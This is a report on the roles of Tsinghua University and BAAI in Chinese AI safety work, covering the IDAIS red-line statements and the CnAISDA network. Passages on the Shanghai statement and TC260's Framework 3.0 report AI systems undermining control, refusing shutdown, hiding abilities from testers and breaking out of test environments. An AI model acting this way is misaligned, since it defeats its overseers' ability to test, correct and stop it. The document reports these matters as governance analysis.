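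Fu Ying approaches the subject as a diplomat. In a speech in Beijing in November 2019, she said superintelligence was still far off, but China and the United States had a special responsibility to think about what was coming. She recalled that the Americans and the Soviets had accepted some limits only after crises that threatened to destroy humanity, and asked whether the world needed another such crisis. The 2024 statement similarly cites the Cold War as an example of rivals cooperating to prevent a catastrophe, but the comparison is too common to show that she wrote that passage.

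Yao's public remarks at the first dialogue were brief and general, with an appeal to "work together as a global community". He went further in May 2024 in a co-authored article in *Science*. According to yfchuhai, a Chinese business site, he and his co-authors, who included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, warned that uncontrolled AI development could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

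Huang Tiejun has the longest record on AI risk. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces it to a 2015 article in which he welcomed a machine "superbrain" but conceded that it might turn out to be a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of AGI, which Logogram considers early but muddled. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 he instead favoured faster work on defences, which he compared to building a stronger shield rather than blunting the spear.

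Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety mainly to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists. This suspicion is weakest for someone who started talking about it in 2015. Logogram also doubts that the statements are propaganda for foreigners, since most of those it examined were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. Its more serious criticism is that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, despite its chairman's concern about the subject.

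### From Oxford to London

The table shows the hosts and partners of each dialogue and the known signatories from Tsinghua and BAAI. It counts Fu Ying with Tsinghua and Zhang Hongjiang with BAAI.

| Dialogue | Hosts and partners | Tsinghua | BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan |
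| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie, He Tianxing | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Xu Wei, He Tianxing | None |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, possibly others | None known |

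At Oxford and Venice, the overlap between Tsinghua and BAAI was that people from both signed the same statements, along with Zhang Hongjiang's shared post while he held it. Tang Jie, a former vice-president of BAAI, signed in Venice as a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu AI's chief scientist. BAAI hosted only the Beijing dialogue. There was no overlap in Shanghai. For London, Tsinghua's reports name Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the signatories and mention nobody from BAAI, so a BAAI signature is unlikely but possible.

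The Oxford meeting, held at the country house of Ditchley Park, had already produced much of the Beijing programme. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The text, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), includes proposals for registration of advanced models, independent audits and the spending target of one third. Its 19 signatories also asked for "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies. The Beijing statement later specified the lines, which the Oxford text had left undefined, but did not repeat the shutdown rule.

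Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the Venice participants' plan, which would require developers to show their governments that a system would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Early-warning thresholds would mark when a model came close to a red line. Above a threshold, testing would no longer be enough, and the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the design makes harm improbable. Ya-Qin Zhang was present in Venice but is missing from the list of signatories, perhaps by mistake.

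The Shanghai statement concentrated on deception, the last of the Beijing red lines. It said that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and it asked for red lines that an international body could help verify. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not among the 32 signatories, even though the laboratory co-hosted the meeting.

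The London declaration of April 2026 is mainly about people who misuse AI, whereas the earlier texts gave much of their attention to AI escaping human control. In the full text, included in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories forecast that groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected some damage whatever governments did, because preparation had started too late. They wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure urgently and to require testing of the most capable models before release, under a legal agreement and not just voluntary promises. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to the models so that defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

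The signatories thought biological misuse was developing more slowly, but they warned that it too could be catastrophic. They wrote that in two years leading AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at tasks such as planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. They proposed requiring screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and restricting access to the most dangerous biological capabilities. Models that anyone can download are a particular problem because developers cannot recall them after release. The declaration's main remedy for these models is to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their training data. The signatories assigned special responsibility for coordination to the United States and China.

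### Do the dialogues continue the 2019 principles?

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 and co-hosted IDAIS-Beijing five years later, so the red lines can look like the next stage of the same project. The Chinese title of the 2024 statement, which means "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", adds to that impression. The texts also share themes. The Beijing AI Principles recommended research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, as well as global cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", and the Oxford signatories wanted governments to "rein in reckless competition".

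The 2024 statement does not mention the principles, and most of its content cannot have come from them. The principles contain no prohibited capabilities, registration, audits or spending target, and their drafters also worried that governance might hinder the proper use of AI. The red lines do not cover employment, consent or education, which take up much of the 2019 text. The Oxford statement is a much closer precursor. It was only five months old and contained the same main proposals, and eleven of its signatories also signed in Beijing.

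Only Zeng Yi is documented in both texts, as lead drafter of the principles and as a signatory of the red lines. He has also written a paper with Guan and other colleagues on red lines against existential risks from AI. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang led BAAI when it released the principles, but neither is known to have drafted them. Xue Lan's earlier work was on the national committee's separate text. There is therefore some continuity in Zeng's thinking and in BAAI's willingness to sponsor such texts, but almost none through Tsinghua, because Zeng does not work there and the university has not endorsed the red lines.

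The rival explanation is that a small group of senior scientists appears wherever people discuss the dangers of AI. Of the seven Tsinghua and BAAI signatories in Beijing, all but Huang signed at least one other statement, and Yao signed all five. Members of the group also meet outside the series. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Xue chaired a session of a forum on frontier AI in which Yao took part, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). The next day, Ya-Qin Zhang and Bengio were at another forum there, hosted by Concordia AI (Concordia AI, 2024). Yao, Hinton and Bengio also attended a meeting of CnAISDA, a Chinese network for AI safety, the day after IDAIS-Shanghai ended (Secrss, 2025).

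The lists of signatories suggest that Tsinghua's place in the series depends on Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped to start it and did not need BAAI to bring them in. Tsinghua's signatories grew from two at Oxford to six in Shanghai, while BAAI's went from one to three and then to none. If the partnership between Tsinghua and BAAI were behind the dialogues, Tsinghua's presence should have shrunk when BAAI's did.

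Hosting, rather than the small size of the group, probably explains why BAAI's numbers peaked in Beijing, because local hosts bring their own people. In Shanghai, too, three signatories had posts at the Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and two came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. BAAI's absence that July is harder to explain, since its people had signed abroad in Oxford and Venice. The United States had put BAAI on its Entity List four months earlier, which may have made an invitation awkward, but no account of the meeting mentions this.

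## Tsinghua and BAAI as members of China's AI safety network

The professors and BAAI leaders who signed the IDAIS statements did so as individuals, but Tsinghua and BAAI are institutional members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research bodies that launched in February 2025 during the AI Action Summit in Paris. CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study, test for or coordinate work on the risks of advanced AI. Membership does not necessarily mean that Tsinghua and BAAI work together or have substantial duties in the network.

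### Eight members and one address

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) takes the list of members from the network's website:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- BAAI
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
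- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which is under the same ministry and works mostly on industrial development

The network announced no director at its launch, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls Tsinghua its "clear intellectual and organizational nucleus", noting that the network's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua and that the university is well represented among its experts. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) names seven leading figures. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Xu Wei have posts at Tsinghua, and the other three come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of the seven comes from BAAI, but the network's website lists ten experts, so the rest could include someone from BAAI.

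An address alone is weak evidence, since some member had to supply one. The network's events are stronger evidence. Xue's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the launch in Paris, so Tsinghua professors headed both hosts. Three of the four co-hosts of a workshop that the network organised in Shanghai in July 2026 were Tsinghua bodies, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). BAAI hosted neither event.

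### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. China attended and signed the summit's declaration but had no such body. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it wanted one until BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers on an AI safety panel welcomed the idea in response to remarks by Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States. Elmgren and Guest reported in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly called for a Chinese institute at another conference a month later. Both were Tsinghua professors and among the best-known advocates of the idea.

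Also in July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. The goal appeared alongside public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The leadership did not call for an institute in the decision, and the official explanation was about risks to jobs, privacy and international norms. Some observers still took the goal as a sign that the leadership would support an institute.

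Several groups then tried to become the national institute. Shanghai had launched a local body that July, and Beijing followed in September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance under Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng's institute shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI", using the standard abbreviation for an AI safety institute, and hosted its British counterpart in October.

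Neither local body became a member of CnAISDA, but the Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, did, and the website lists Zeng as an expert. Singer and colleagues also report that in September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Zeng's plan may have become the official one under different management, or several groups may already have been using the name.

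Zeng has continued to build other networks. According to a notice from Beijing Normal University, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched an international research network on AI development and governance in 2025. The two are also listed first among the contributors to a World Internet Conference report on AI safety, in which Bu Yuyan of BAAI is also credited.

China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Elmgren and Guest thought China risked creating an institute on a Western model that the Western-led network would then turn away. They also thought the rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai was delaying a decision. A coalition of existing bodies eased both problems because it cost little and did not require the government to choose between the two cities.

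### What each institution contributes

Tsinghua's main contribution is access to officials and foreigners. Xue advises the State Council, and Fu Ying knows foreign governments from her diplomatic career. I-AIIG also runs an annual international forum. According to I-AIIG (2026), it co-hosted an official side event with nearly 200 participants at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

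Singer and colleagues list BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the members that have done substantial work on evaluating AI models for safety. The three bodies' tests check for problems ranging from outputs that harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues do not say which body ran which tests, and they warn that the tests' quality is sometimes unclear. They also report that Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

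Two of the paper's three authors, Elmgren and Guest, had earlier described BAAI's role differently. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, recommended CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to foreigners interested in evaluations, and BAAI to those interested in international cooperation. They knew of some technical safety work at BAAI but thought its work as a convener mattered more. The October 2025 article by Elmgren and colleagues again credits CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory with evaluations and calls BAAI "a key convener". BAAI's reputation is therefore more secure as a convener than as an evaluator. Its 2023 and 2024 conferences each had a forum on AI safety, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna.

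Tsinghua has also started working on evaluation. At the July 2026 workshop, Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of the most advanced models. Xu Wei, Yao's deputy at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, spoke on benchmarking. If the network ever tests models in its own name, it could draw on Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory without needing BAAI.

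### The search for joint safety work

There is little evidence that Tsinghua and BAAI work together on AI safety, even inside the network. In July 2025 CAICT released a framework of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CCID and others. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, does not mention BAAI in its report on the framework. The speakers I-AIIG names from the July 2026 workshop came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists no one from Tsinghua or BAAI among the leaders of an AI safety standards group that first met in March 2026. The chair is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the four vice-chairs are from CAICT and state security or cybersecurity bodies.

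The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026 by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, might have brought the two together. It is the country's most detailed official guidance on AI risk, and much of it concerns dangers that the IDAIS signatories had described. The committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and that its development could outrun human control. One passage describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments to attack real systems.

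But Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only two of the bodies that helped the committee draft the framework: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It describes the others only as professional institutions, research institutes and companies. Staff from Tsinghua or BAAI may have contributed, and the framework has its own acknowledgements, but neither the announcement nor the preface gives either institution a leading role.

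BAAI's conference on 12 and 13 June 2026 would have been another natural occasion for the two institutions to present safety work together. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, lists AI safety among the conference's topics. Liu Sitong (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, counted 25 seminars and 200 presentations and dialogues. The most prominent speaker on security was Whitfield Diffie, one of the founders of modern cryptography, who discussed relations between humans and AI with Li Chaozhuo, a security researcher at BAAI. Neither report names a Tsinghua speaker on safety. One could easily have spoken in a smaller session, but the two institutions evidently did not make safety a joint highlight of the conference.

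BAAI and Tsinghua still work together on other subjects, so the shortage of joint safety work does not mean that relations have broken down. A headline in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) credits them with discovering a neural mechanism by which memory regulates sleep.

### A victory or a label?

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's creation "a significant victory" for the experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Their best evidence is the document the network presented in Paris. In it, the network calls for scientific agreement on red lines, early warning of systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. France and India had announced their counterparts a month earlier without discussing the possibility that advanced AI would be hard to control.

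Fu wrote that the network was "established with government support", and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended the Paris summit, gave a much less favorable assessment, describing CnAISDA as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body". The author expected it mainly to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and suspected that it took this form because no Chinese institution led the field and the government had not settled on an approach.

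Later evidence supports much of this description. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. By comparison, the British institute started with about £50 million a year and later employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA's name also seems to suit its audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

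The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the network largely to gain a place in global discussions, and they found few signs of a domestic role. They count it as a victory that worried experts gained an official platform. A sceptic can accept that and still ask whether the platform has changed anything inside China.

So far it is hard to show that the network has influenced official thinking. China's first official AI safety framework already included a scenario in which AI competes with humans for control, according to a Reuters report on China's preparations for such risks, which The Straits Times carried in 2026. That framework appeared in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA's launch. As far as is known, President Xi Jinping first mentioned the loss of control of AI in public in July 2026. Even then, it was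 unclear whether China's leaders shared the international safety community's concern about AI systems with the wrong goals, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Xue and others may well have influenced official thinking as individual advisers, but they were already advising before the network existed.

CnAISDA's known activities up to late 2026 are mostly meetings and documents. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. David Patterson, another Turing Award winner, joined Yao, Hinton and Bengio there. CAICT's framework of commitments came out at the same session. It added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to promises that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had made in December 2024.

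The July 2026 workshop was smaller but more technical. More than 70 people discussed how to assess the most advanced models and how countries might recognise each other's safety standards. They included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. This is useful work for a body meant to connect China with foreign institutes, and close to what Geopolitechs had predicted.

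Even CnAISDA's foreign role now has a competitor. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with 29 founding member countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). Framework 3.0's clause on international cooperation names this organisation as a platform to use and does not mention CnAISDA. Governments could negotiate in the new organisation while scientists compare tests through CnAISDA, but CnAISDA lacks the backing of member states.

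### BAAI on the Entity List

American institutions have had particular difficulty dealing with BAAI since the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the list bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. They say the usual justification is a link to foreign military activity, but they do not give the department's specific reason for listing BAAI.

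The list does not prohibit non-commercial contact, so an American scientist can still sit on a panel with someone from BAAI. It is less clear what counts as a technology transfer in AI safety work. Explaining how to test whether a model can help build a weapon, or sharing the software for the test, could pass on valuable technical knowledge. Elmgren and colleagues are sure that the listing will discourage contact, and a cautious university lawyer would understandably advise against a joint project even if the rules might allow it.

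Neither of the two studies by Singer, Elmgren and Guest mentions a similar listing for Tsinghua, though some Tsinghua units may still be subject to American restrictions. Tsinghua has remained in contact with American institutions. Its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich in February 2026. CISS reported the next month that the subjects included the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. A policy discussion of this kind would probably have been lawful with BAAI too. But Tsinghua is the easier member for Americans to approach if they want to talk to CnAISDA, and the network already uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number.
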